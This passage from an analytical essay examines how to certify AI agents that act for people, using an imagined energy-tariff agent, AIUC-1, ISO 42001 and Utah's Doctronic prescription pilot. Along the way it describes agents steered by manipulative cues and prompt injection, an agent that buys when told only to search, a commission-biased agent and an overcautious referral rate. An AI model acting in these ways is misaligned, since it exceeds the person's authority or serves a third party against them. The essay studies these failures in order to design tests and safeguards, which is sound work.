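By this reasoning, the tariff agent's provider would probably be a fiduciary, because it offers to act for the household, collects its data and serves it for years. This is a moral and legal argument, not a description of current law. Lange adds that fiduciary doctrine can bind a company even when its terms of service deny the duty. A certificate shouldn't promise that duty until a court applies the doctrine to an AI provider.

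Moving the duty to the company answers the objection about tools, but it doesn't show whether the company is keeping that duty. Disclosure, the easiest part of Erickson's proposal to adopt, also seems too weak to rely on. When Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without a warning. Disclosure does even less when an agent acts alone, since the household may not read it until after the contract is signed. A certifier would do better to bar the provider from taking payments that depend on which supplier the agent picks.

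Lange also points out that a company can breach a fiduciary duty without harming anyone. For example, an agent funded by commissions may have chosen well so far only because the sponsor happened to be the cheapest. It would pass tests of outcomes, so the certifier also needs to read the provider's contracts and system prompts.

### Counterparties that steer the agent

Even an agent with a perfectly loyal provider has to deal with sellers, who want it to choose them. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI shopkeeper in the company's office understood its job, but its customers, employees who were joking around, still talked it into selling goods, including tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

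Researchers study this in artificial markets. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built one in which agents for customers search, negotiate and pay, while other agents act for restaurants and building contractors. The best models got their customers close to the ideal result, but only when the search tool returned ideal results. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a good one. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) randomly changes the listings in a mock online shop to find out what causes an agent to buy.

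Much of what influences these agents' choices has nothing to do with the product. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts shifted agents' choices by large and predictable amounts. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) attached misleading cues to inferior options and found that even highly capable models could pass over the best one. Alhamoud, in *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, tested 19 techniques that writers of product comparisons use to influence people and found that the techniques affected how all seven models, including GPT-5.4, ranked products.

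According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), shopping agents penalise products labelled "Sponsored" but favour those the platform endorses. A seller could exploit this by making a paid promotion look like an endorsement.

Sellers can also learn from the agent how much its principal would pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that the description an agent carries of its principal can reveal this even if the agent never names a price. A Project Deal agent looking for a bike did name one, announcing in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend. It bought a bike for $65, but a shrewder seller might have held out for more.

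### How to test for these failures

The easiest way to test for a conflict of interest is to change who pays. Suppose a certifier runs the tariff agent twice on the same 400 invented households, first with a system prompt in which the provider earns a commission from supplier X, then with one that differs only in naming supplier Y instead. If the agent picks X for 124 households in the first round and 88 in the second, the commission has shifted a net 36 choices, or 9% of the total. An agent's choices also vary from run to run, so the certifier should repeat the first round unchanged to see how much the count varies by chance.

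In some of these cases the sponsored tariff should be the best one. Otherwise, an agent that avoids every sponsor would do well on the test but fail the households that a sponsored tariff suits. The certifier also has to let the commission affect the whole process, including which questions the agent asks and which tariffs it retrieves. If the tester supplies the questions and the list of offers, the swap can't detect the kind of influence that Li describes.

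Swapping the commission works only for incentives that the certifier can change. If a developer has trained a model to prefer one supplier, a new system prompt may make no difference, and the choices will look steady because the bias is always there. Comparing the agent with a reference agent can expose this. For the tariff agent, the reference could be a plain program that lists every permitted tariff and ranks them by preferences the household recorded beforehand:

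$$\text{shortfall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(V_i^{\text{ref}} - V_i^{\text{agent}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of households, $V_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the value to household $i$ of the reference's choice, and $V_i^{\text{agent}}$ is the value of the tariff agent's choice. If the reference saves an average of £110 a year and the agent saves £97, the shortfall is £13. A household may reasonably give up some savings for a fixed price, so the values should include that preference. Otherwise, an agent will score worse for doing what the household wanted. The certifier should also check whether the shortfall is larger when the agent chooses one particular supplier.

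No simple program can serve as the reference for bargaining. Project Deal suggests instead having different models negotiate over the same items for the same people. The reference should be a strong model from another developer, since two models from one company could share a weakness. The result applies only to the counterparties in the test, so the certificate should name them.

To test for steering, the certifier takes a tariff that the agent has correctly rejected and makes it misleadingly attractive by adding a "recommended" badge, a false deadline or a flattering review, or by moving it to the top of the list. The household's best choice hasn't changed, so the agent's choice shouldn't change either. The certifier also needs to include some genuine changes, such as a price cut, because otherwise an agent that ignored all new information would pass. Some cases should have no offer worth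 taking, to test whether the agent buys anyway. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, which uses data from 31,865 shopping sessions, reports that models prompted to imitate real shoppers tended to buy more than the shoppers did.

A bounded domain makes some of these weaknesses easy to repair. Ordinary software can collect all the offers before the agent sees any, which makes the first-proposal bias matter much less. It can also shuffle the offers, strip out badges and sales text, and keep the household's limits out of messages to suppliers.

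### Delegate or trustee

All these tests need a standard for what counts as serving the person. Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who votes as the people they represent would, and a trustee, who uses their own judgement about what is good for them. An agent faces the same choice when the person it acts for wants something that seems unwise. For example, a household that dislikes fuss may refuse any tariff with cheap night-time electricity, even though it would soon get used to the tariff and save £150 a year.

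Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using 100 invented American voters, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. As delegates, four models predicted how each person would vote on various policies. As trustees, they estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person in the short and long term, and a formula then combined the estimates. One version was

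$$U(\alpha) = \alpha\, u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long}}$$

Here $u_{\text{short}}$ and $u_{\text{long}}$ are the model's estimates for one option, $\alpha$ is the weight on the short term, and the agent chooses the option with the higher $U$. Suppose the tariff agent scores the night-time tariff at 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and the existing tariff at 60 and 50. It keeps the existing tariff if $\alpha$ is 0.8 (58 to 40), but chooses the night-time tariff if $\alpha$ is 0.2 (70 to 52). Whoever sets $\alpha$ therefore largely determines which tariff is chosen, and the household may never be told about the setting.

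On five subjects where experts broadly agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, trustees that gave more weight to the long term generally voted closer to the expert view. On contested subjects, their votes moved towards the position the model took when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's votes matched that default position 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. Across the models, agreement with the default rose most for Republican voters, from 19% to nearly 62%, while it fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats.

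Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off between better-informed decisions and bias. Their results may be less favourable to trustees than this suggests. On all five expert subjects, the models' default positions already matched the experts', so the experiment can't show whether a trustee used good judgement or simply voted for the default. The voters were also invented, so nobody could say whether a trustee's vote had served them.

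A trustee's loyalty is also harder to check. If a delegate picks a sponsored tariff that the household would have rejected, the tester can see the mismatch. But a trustee's provider can always defend the same choice by claiming that the tariff was better for the household in the long run, using estimates from its own model. The control run without personal data also helps here. If the agent's view of what is best for each household hardly changes in that run, it is applying its defaults to everyone.

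In a bounded domain, it is safer for the agent to act as a delegate, except where the specification allows otherwise, and to advise as a trustee. If it thinks the household is making a mistake, it can explain why and leave the decision to them. Erickson likewise wants a fiduciary agent to warn people of risks as an adviser would, without becoming a moral authority.

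## Who could issue the certificate

Some tests of a proxy agent require access that its provider may be reluctant to give. To check whether the invented tariff agent is loyal, for example, a certifier has to read the provider's contracts and system prompts. The certifier must also be able to interpret what it finds and have no stake in the result. Six kinds of body could issue the certificate, and each has a weakness.

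| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Access to the agent | Who usually pays | Who answers for a wrong certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the system best | None | Full | The developer | The developer, as far as its terms allow |
| Private certifier | Can specialise in agents | Weak if clients can shop around | By contract | The developer | The certifier, if it has accepted liability |
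| Accredited certification body | Strong on organisations, newer to agents | An outside accreditor checks it | By contract | The developer | The certifier, which can lose its accreditation |
| Sector regulator | Knows the harms in its field, may lack engineers | Independent of the developer, open to political pressure | By legal power | Taxpayers or the industry | Officials, politically more than financially |
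| Insurer | Knows what claims cost | Has money at stake, but only on insured losses | As a condition of cover | The developer, through premiums | The insurer, on valid claims |
| Platform where the agent acts | Sees what agents do on its own site | May compete with the agent | Sees actions, not the principal's wishes | The platform or the developer | Often nobody |

### The developer's own tests

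A developer can test its agent sooner and more cheaply than anyone else, but it also chooses which results to present. Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah, told the state about a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), reports that the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

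Urgent care is a different task from renewing medicine for a long-term condition. Physicians who later reviewed the system's recommendations to renew real prescriptions agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The gap doesn't prove the first figure wrong, since the two measure different things. But a certifier should take its test cases from the specification and not accept even good results from a related task.

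### AIUC-1, a private certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up funded by venture capital, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a certification scheme specifically for AI agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls, which are measures a company must have in place, in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives examples such as logging an agent's actions and telling users that they are dealing with an AI system.

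The scheme mainly addresses the worries of businesses that buy agents. For customer service, Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists data leaks, invented answers, unsafe use of tools, harmful output, poor handoffs to a person, and prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that the agent follows as an instruction.

#### How an agent gets the certificate

The first step in an assessment is to decide which agents it will cover, usually starting with the riskiest. The whole assessment takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's policies, documents, safeguards and testing, and then help close them. AIUC also runs the technical tests. The company chooses an outside auditor, who collects evidence and writes the report. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter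 between audits.

Schellman was the first authorised auditor. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says auditors review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts (inputs designed to make it misbehave) before it can be certified.

BSI, the British standards body, has a narrower role. It offers the "Operational Controls Audit", which assesses a company's AI governance, policies, processes and operational controls against the scheme's requirements (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). For a buyer, BSI's name on the audit means that BSI examined how the company runs its agent, while AIUC did the adversarial testing.

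Testing a proxy agent with those thousands of hostile prompts would fill a gap left by the Princeton reliability experiment, which included no attacks. The results would be weaker evidence of how often the agent errs in ordinary use, because attackers' prompts don't represent households' requests. None of the six domains is specifically about fidelity. The tariff agent could resist every attack, keep perfect logs and still choose variable prices for a household that can't stand them. Zeltser adds that in the safety and society domains, which involve more judgement, a company can satisfy some requirements with documents alone.

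#### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

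AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents. TRUSTe had no such reason when it gave privacy seals to websites it had barely checked. The reply is persuasive for mistakes that lead to large claims. If a certified agent leaked a million customer records, the insurer could lose far more than it had earned from the certificate.

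The case for having insurers issue the certificate is less persuasive for the small, scattered losses that a proxy agent is likely to cause. Suppose an agent that chooses tariffs for households puts 500 of them on the wrong one, at a cost of £80 each. Together they lose £40,000, but if only one household in 20 notices and claims, the insurer pays at most £2,000. An insurer can also cover a poor agent at a higher premium and still make money, whereas a certifier should refuse to certify it.

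The AIUC-1 scheme separates some roles. According to an AWS listing for AIUC-1 services, an auditing firm can't also help its client prepare for the audit. AIUC itself, however, helps clients close gaps before it tests them. That may well produce safer agents, but it also means AIUC can end up judging safeguards it recommended.

The company seeking the certificate also has a lot of influence. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what to certify and with which tools and data. It can also choose among auditors who compete for repeat business. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. They should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

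### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 has the outside supervision that AIUC-1 lacks. Its certifiers can be accredited by national bodies that don't sell the certificates. One certifier, BSI, is accredited by ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in the United Kingdom.

ISO 42001 applies to an organisation's AI management system, the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to control its AI work. The audit has two stages, typically 4 to 12 weeks apart, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. In the second stage, the auditor tests whether the organisation manages its AI risks and obligations effectively in practice.

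Such an auditor might confirm that the tariff agent's provider logs every complaint, assigns someone to investigate it, and reviews its risks each year. These practices make the provider more likely to find and fix faults, but they don't measure how the agent behaves. The provider could follow all of them properly while its agent made a severe error in one switch out of 50.

Schellman, which audits for both schemes, presents them as complementary. Zeltser, who doesn't sell audits for either, also suggests that buyers look for both. Even together, the schemes give a proxy agent's principal no independently accredited test of the agent's choices. The risk-management frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency, don't fill this gap, because they offer no direct route to certification.

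Laws that require audits of AI developers have a similar limit. An auditor may find that a developer followed its safety plan, but other companies can build the developer's model into agents that the auditor has never seen. The tariff agent's prompts, tools and spending limits would need to be examined separately.

### Platforms that can refuse an agent

The tariff agent may have to log in to the household's account with its present supplier, which has an obvious reason to keep it out. Online shopping has led to a similar dispute. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that could shop inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that Comet didn't identify itself as an automated agent. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a user should have that user's permissions.

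In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should control this kind of access. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has. The holder can revoke the delegation at any time. The agent acts as the holder's representative and gains no right to bypass security checks or exceed limits on how many requests it may send.

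Three regimes could govern which agents may act on a platform. Under platform control, the platform may exclude any agent. Under user control, the account holder may use any agent. Under certified delegation, the platform may exclude agents that don't meet a verifiable standard, but it can't exclude an agent that does merely because it is automated.

#### How control affects investment

In Zhang and Xu's model, the user, the agent's provider and the platform first invest in working together. For instance, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform improves its fraud detection. A contract can't fully specify these investments, and they are worth less outside the partnership. The three then bargain over the gains. Each party receives its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to the total across every order in which the three could join.

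A simplified example with invented numbers shows why control matters. Suppose households have accounts on a tariff-comparison site, and adapting the tariff agent to the site would cost its provider £45,000 and create gains of £120,000. If the site can block the agent, nothing is gained unless the households, the site and the provider all take part, so each gets a third, or £40,000. The provider would lose £5,000, so it doesn't adapt the agent, even though the total gains would exceed the cost by £75,000. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because the site could demand its share after the provider had spent the money.

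If the site can't block the agent, the site adds nothing to these gains, so the user and provider get £60,000 each and the provider goes ahead. But suppose the agent overloads the site and exposes other people's data, causing £25,000 of harm, of which the provider bears £5,000. A £10,000 precaution would prevent all of this harm, but the provider won't pay £10,000 to save itself £5,000, so others bear the remaining £20,000.

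Certified delegation makes the precaution a condition of access. The provider then spends £55,000 to get £60,000, so taking part is still worthwhile. The total gain after costs and harm is £65,000, compared with £50,000 under user control and nothing under platform control. But the standard can also be too strict, because the provider would stay away if the precaution cost more than £15,000.

In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification also wastes less value than the other regimes. They call the simulations illustrative because the results depend on assumed parameter values and don't estimate the effects of any real dispute. They also don't claim that one regime is best everywhere. The case for platform control is stronger where identity, private social connections or harm to third parties matter most, while users have the stronger claim where most of the value comes from what they and the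 agent's provider contribute.

#### Why the platform should not certify

Certification loses this benefit if the platform runs it, since the platform could refuse certificates to the same agents it would otherwise have blocked. A platform can supply useful evidence, such as records of agents that ignored its request limits, but an independent body should decide whether that evidence justifies excluding an agent.

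A certificate that grants access is also worth more money, which gives providers another reason to look for a lenient certifier. Zhang and Xu's requirements include explicit authorisation, revocability, records that others can audit and limits on data collection. Meeting these requirements doesn't show that the agent chooses well, and neither does holding one of the certificates that Chan and colleagues propose for counterparties. A certificate should therefore report access requirements and fidelity separately.

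### A regulator's trial: prescription renewal in Utah

Utah has tried giving an AI system narrow authority in stages. The system stands in for the doctor who approves a prescription renewal more than for the patient, so the trial doesn't test how faithfully an agent follows a patient's wishes. It is more useful as an example of how a public body can limit an agent, monitor it and keep the power to stop it.

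#### What the system may do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. It lets Doctronic's system renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a treatment, change one or renew controlled substances, and must keep to a list of about 190 drugs.

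The patient verifies their identity and photographs an old label or the pill bottle. The system compares the photo with pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and may refer it back to a physician.

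The agreement suspends the enforcement of certain rules, but the state did not certify the system and expressly withheld any endorsement. Doctronic needs written approval to mention the agreement in advertising. The Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, whereas a private certifier can withdraw its certificate but usually can't take away an agent's legal permission to operate.

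#### Review in three phases

For the first 250 patients, licensed physicians review each AI-generated decision before the prescription goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review each decision after the prescription goes out. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

If the first 250 cases contained no severe errors, and were independent and typical of later use, they would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the severe error rate is below about 1.2%. If all 1,250 cases were free of severe errors, the limit would fall to about 0.24%. But 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter rule of 250 reviews for each class of medication, but the 250 in the signed agreement is a count of patients, not reviews per class.

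The last phase would be poor at finding rare errors. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and physicians check 5% of them at random. A fault that affects one renewal in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of appearing in a given month's sample. The agreement also lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but does not set the scores needed to move to the next phase.

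#### The first results

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then looked at the disputed cases. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

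The 97% figure is generous. Only the disputed cases seem to have received a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The physicians also based their judgement on information the system had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask about an important symptom.

The system passed the other 28% of requests to a physician. Physicians considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. In a new system, too much caution is safer than too little, and the Office said it was in no hurry to reduce the caution. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. Physicians would then need to review the tuned version too, because the 91% figure applies to the earlier one.

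Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with each other. If the outside evaluators confirm this finding, it would be better evidence than the 97% figure, because it compares the system with how often doctors normally disagree with each other.

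Earlier, after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses under hostile use, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

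#### How independent the regulator was

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The letter asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still approving every renewal.

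The department wrote that it had no interest in the result beyond finding the best policy. But Becker's Hospital Review reports that the department's director had also said the programme was meant to support entrepreneurs whose AI tools challenge existing rules. A regulator with no financial tie to a company can still want the company's trial to succeed.

The criticism led to changes. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, off the list. It also proposed that the system ask patients about signs of bleeding before renewing certain blood thinners, and refer anyone who answers "yes" to a physician. The state's later slides list one drug as removed.

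The memorandum also discussed whether the system should be required to see a patient's full health record, which can include test results missing from pharmacy records. The Office preferred to encourage access without requiring it. It argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with limited information, and that a strict rule would exclude patients who have no regular doctor. It conceded that the comparison is incomplete, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. A certifier that compares an agent with human practice has to allow for information that only the human has.

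Utah has kept the phased design and is using it more widely. In October 2026 it announced three more clinical trials, including a second renewal system, from August AI. Licensed prescribers will again review refills before release at first and only after release in later phases (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). The state is also bringing in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). This addresses the weakest part of the first trial, in which the company's own staff produced the main evidence.

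### Dividing the work

A scheme can combine several candidates, since none has everything a certifier needs. For the tariff agent, the energy regulator could define which errors count as severe and set the limit on them, because that limit is a public decision about risk. An independent laboratory could write the test cases, run them and sign the certificate. An outside body would accredit the laboratory and occasionally repeat some of its tests.

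The provider would have to give the laboratory access to its system prompts, contracts and logs. It could also pay for the testing, as long as it didn't choose the laboratory. If providers paid into a common fund and the scheme assigned laboratories, a laboratory wouldn't win extra business by being lenient. An insurer could use the results to set its premiums, but it shouldn't be able to change the results.

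This would cost more and take longer than a private certificate. For an agent that only sorts a person's photographs, AIUC-1 or even the developer's own tests may be enough. The stronger arrangement makes sense when the agent can sign contracts or when people may not notice that it has harmed them.

### Who pays when a certified agent is wrong

Even with a certificate, the principal bears a loss unless a law or contract shifts it to someone else. Utah's agreement with Doctronic left patients' legal remedies intact, but the company's public terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4 each, so the cap would usually be $200.

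The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. In later slides, the state mentioned updated terms to clarify liability. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, had criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injured patients.

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But liability insurance generally covers only what the insured company owes. If a company's terms validly limit its liability to $200, the patient can't expect the insurer to cover the rest of the loss. This also weakens the AIUC founders' argument, because an insurer has less reason to be strict about agents whose providers have already disclaimed most of their liability.

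The state also protected itself by having Doctronic agree to hold the two state offices harmless from claims arising out of the trial. A public body might never permit a trial without such protection, but it means that officials who misjudge an agent face criticism rather than financial liability.

Utah may settle some of this by law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the state published in November 2026. The draft distinguishes systems that only assist a clinician, systems that act under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the action, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. The company would be treated as a health-care provider, with no protection from malpractice claims. The draft has no bill number yet, and the state is still asking for comments.

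The losses that consumer agents cause are often too small for most people to go to court over. Suppose the tariff agent signs a household up with an unlicensed supplier that disappears with £300 of its money. The household could claim against the agent's provider, if the provider's terms allow it. The provider might then try to recover the money from the company that built the model, or from its own insurer if the loss is larger than the policy's excess. The household may have no claim against the certifier unless the certifier accepted a duty to it.

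A certificate could require the provider to repay any loss from a severe error in full, without asking the household to prove negligence, and to carry insurance or set money aside in case it went out of business. The certifier would pay a share if it had skipped a required test or ignored a failed one. It shouldn't have to pay for every error by a certified agent, because a limit of one severe error in 1,000 switches already allows for some. Making it liable for those errors would drive careful certifiers out of the market or push their fees beyond what a small developer could afford.

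## Checking authority and renewing the certificate after release

When the hypothetical tariff agent asks a supplier for a new contract, the supplier needs to know that a competent body has certified this kind of agent and that this household has authorised this switch. The certificate can't establish the household's authorisation, because it covers every copy of the agent and doesn't identify any household. The authorisation covers only the household's own agent and task, and doesn't show whether the agent is any good.

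### Why a valid login is not enough

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. The shop records an order from the person's account, the agent provider records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

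An agent told to search but not buy can still place an order, because the shop checks only whether the agent has access to the person's account. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets software into an account without the person's password. The software presents an access token, which the site accepts as permission. The person may have approved the token weeks earlier for shopping in general, so it still works on a day when they asked only for a search. The shop doesn't receive the instruction not to buy, which stays in the agent provider's system.

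Some people give the agent their password instead of a token. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* describes this as common and notes that a business may then struggle to distinguish the agent from its customer. A business that doesn't know it is dealing with an agent won't know to check for a certificate.

Stronger logins alone don't solve the problem. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports a warning from Dominic Forrest of iProov that a valid passkey, a cryptographic replacement for a password, doesn't show whether a person or an agent approved an action. Forrest recommends face verification, which iProov sells, but his point applies to any credential that an agent can use on its own.

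### One purchase under a signed mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, gives an agent a mandate for a particular purchase instead of general access. Suppose a person tells the agent to buy a plain blue shirt for under $30. The agent first turns this request into limits that software can check, such as one shirt from a list of acceptable items, from either of two named shops, for no more than $30.

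The agent sends these limits to a "trusted surface", a screen that displays them and asks the person to approve. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't allow a language model to run this screen, which makes it harder for an agent to show the person one set of limits and get a signature on another. Approval produces two signed mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay. Both are "open", meaning they contain limits but no particular order. They also contain the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows. AP2's *Agent Authorization* gives an example of a mandate that lasts one hour.

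The agent then finds a shirt for $27, and the shop signs a description of the order. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key. Each mandate contains a cryptographic hash of the order, a short code that stops matching if anyone changes the item or the price.

Two parties check the mandates before any money moves. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the payment mandate against the person's limits and releases a credential for this purchase. The shop confirms that the hash matches its order and that the order meets the limits on items and shops. If the shop's software doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat the check as failed. Conventional software must do these checks, even at a shop that uses a language model to talk to customers.

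Finally, the shop and its payment processor issue signed receipts. Together with the mandates, the receipts let an investigator reconstruct what the person approved and what each party saw.

If the person had asked only for a search, they would not have signed a mandate, and a shop that follows AP2 would have had to refuse the order. A shop that doesn't use mandates lacks this protection. AP2 has an error code for this case, but the agent may take it as a signal to use an ordinary checkout, which it could complete itself if it has the person's password. A certifier should therefore send the agent to a test shop that rejects mandates and check whether the agent hands the purchase back to the person.

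The certifier should also test whether the agent uses one open mandate twice. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but a shop can't see what the agent has shown to other shops. The credential provider has a better chance of noticing the reuse, because both payments may pass through it.

### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to provide portable evidence of what a person authorised. The FIDO Alliance is the industry body that promotes passkeys. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates consent, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it.

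Verifiable Intent links up to three signed credentials, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms and a summary by Legal Context Protocol. A credential provider signs the first, which lasts about a year and ties the person's identity and card to a key on their device. The person uses that key to sign the second, which covers either a finished purchase and lasts about 15 minutes, or a set of limits for the agent and lasts from 24 hours to 30 days. If the person signed limits, the agent adds a third credential for the purchase it makes.

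The tariff agent may switch only once a quarter, so even limits that last 30 days would expire between switches. The household would have to sign new limits before each switch. Four signatures a year is not much to ask, and each is a chance to confirm that nobody at home depends on medical equipment.

Google and Mastercard have given both frameworks to the FIDO Alliance to develop into shared standards. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* describes two working groups. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group on how agents prove whom they act for, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group on payments. These companies can get a standard adopted quickly, but they would bear some of the cost if it made them liable for agents' mistakes. NIST says the work on tying an agent's credentials to a user's identity is still in its early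 phases.

### What a signature leaves open

AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence, how to retrieve it or how to use it to resolve a dispute. Luitel points out that it also doesn't specify who bears the loss. In its announcement of Verifiable Intent, Mastercard promises "clear proof of authorization, accountability, and recourse", but a signed record gives a person recourse only if a law or contract requires someone to pay. In the United States, protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, according to Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer quoted in Biometric Update.

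AP2 also doesn't cover how ordinary language is turned into structured limits. If the agent turns "under $30 including delivery" into a $30 limit on the shirt alone and the person approves it without noticing, every later check will use the wrong limit. Luitel wants the provider to keep the original request with the approved limits so that an investigator can compare them. A short-lived reference number would also accompany the task and appear in every company's records.

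The current version of AP2 also does not cover one shopping agent passing its authority to another. Under Luitel's rule, the second agent must keep the same task reference and stay within the original limits. Until a standard can enforce this rule, the tariff agent's specification should forbid the agent from passing its authority to another agent.

Some wishes can't become mandate limits. Anyone who adds a new kind of limit to AP2 has to supply a format for it and a procedure for evaluating it. A supplier can easily check "No contract longer than 12 months" against its own offer. But to check the tariff agent's minimum saving of £60 a year, a supplier would need the household's meter readings, its current contract and a forecasting method. The household would have to give a seller private information just so the seller could confirm that the deal was worth having. It makes more sense for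 the agent's own checking software to test the saving, and for the certifier to test that software.

A signature can prove that a person consented to these terms, but not that the agent chose well. If one approved shop sells the shirt for $29 and the other sells the same shirt for $19, either purchase satisfies the mandate. A provider that earns a commission from the more expensive shop could have its agent buy the $29 shirt and still produce valid signatures. Pico (2026), in *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills*, reports that the Verifiable Intent specification acknowledges a similar gap between authorising an agent and being able to trust it. Pico's post promotes a product meant to fill the gap, but the distinction is sound. Evidence that the agent chooses well has to come from tests of fidelity, reliability and loyalty.

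### The US position in late 2026

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published in February, outlined a possible NIST project. According to Luitel, it concentrated on agents working inside organisations and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. That would have excluded most cases in which a consumer's agent deals with a shop.

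NIST has since widened the project's scope. Biometric Update reports that NIST received about 650 emailed responses and that its identity lead, Ryan Galluzzo, told a FIDO conference the project would include consumer uses. More respondents favoured adapting existing standards than designing new ones. In its blog post, which draws on the responses, NIST warns against shared passwords, access keys that last too long, overly broad permissions and so many approval requests that people click "allow" without reading.

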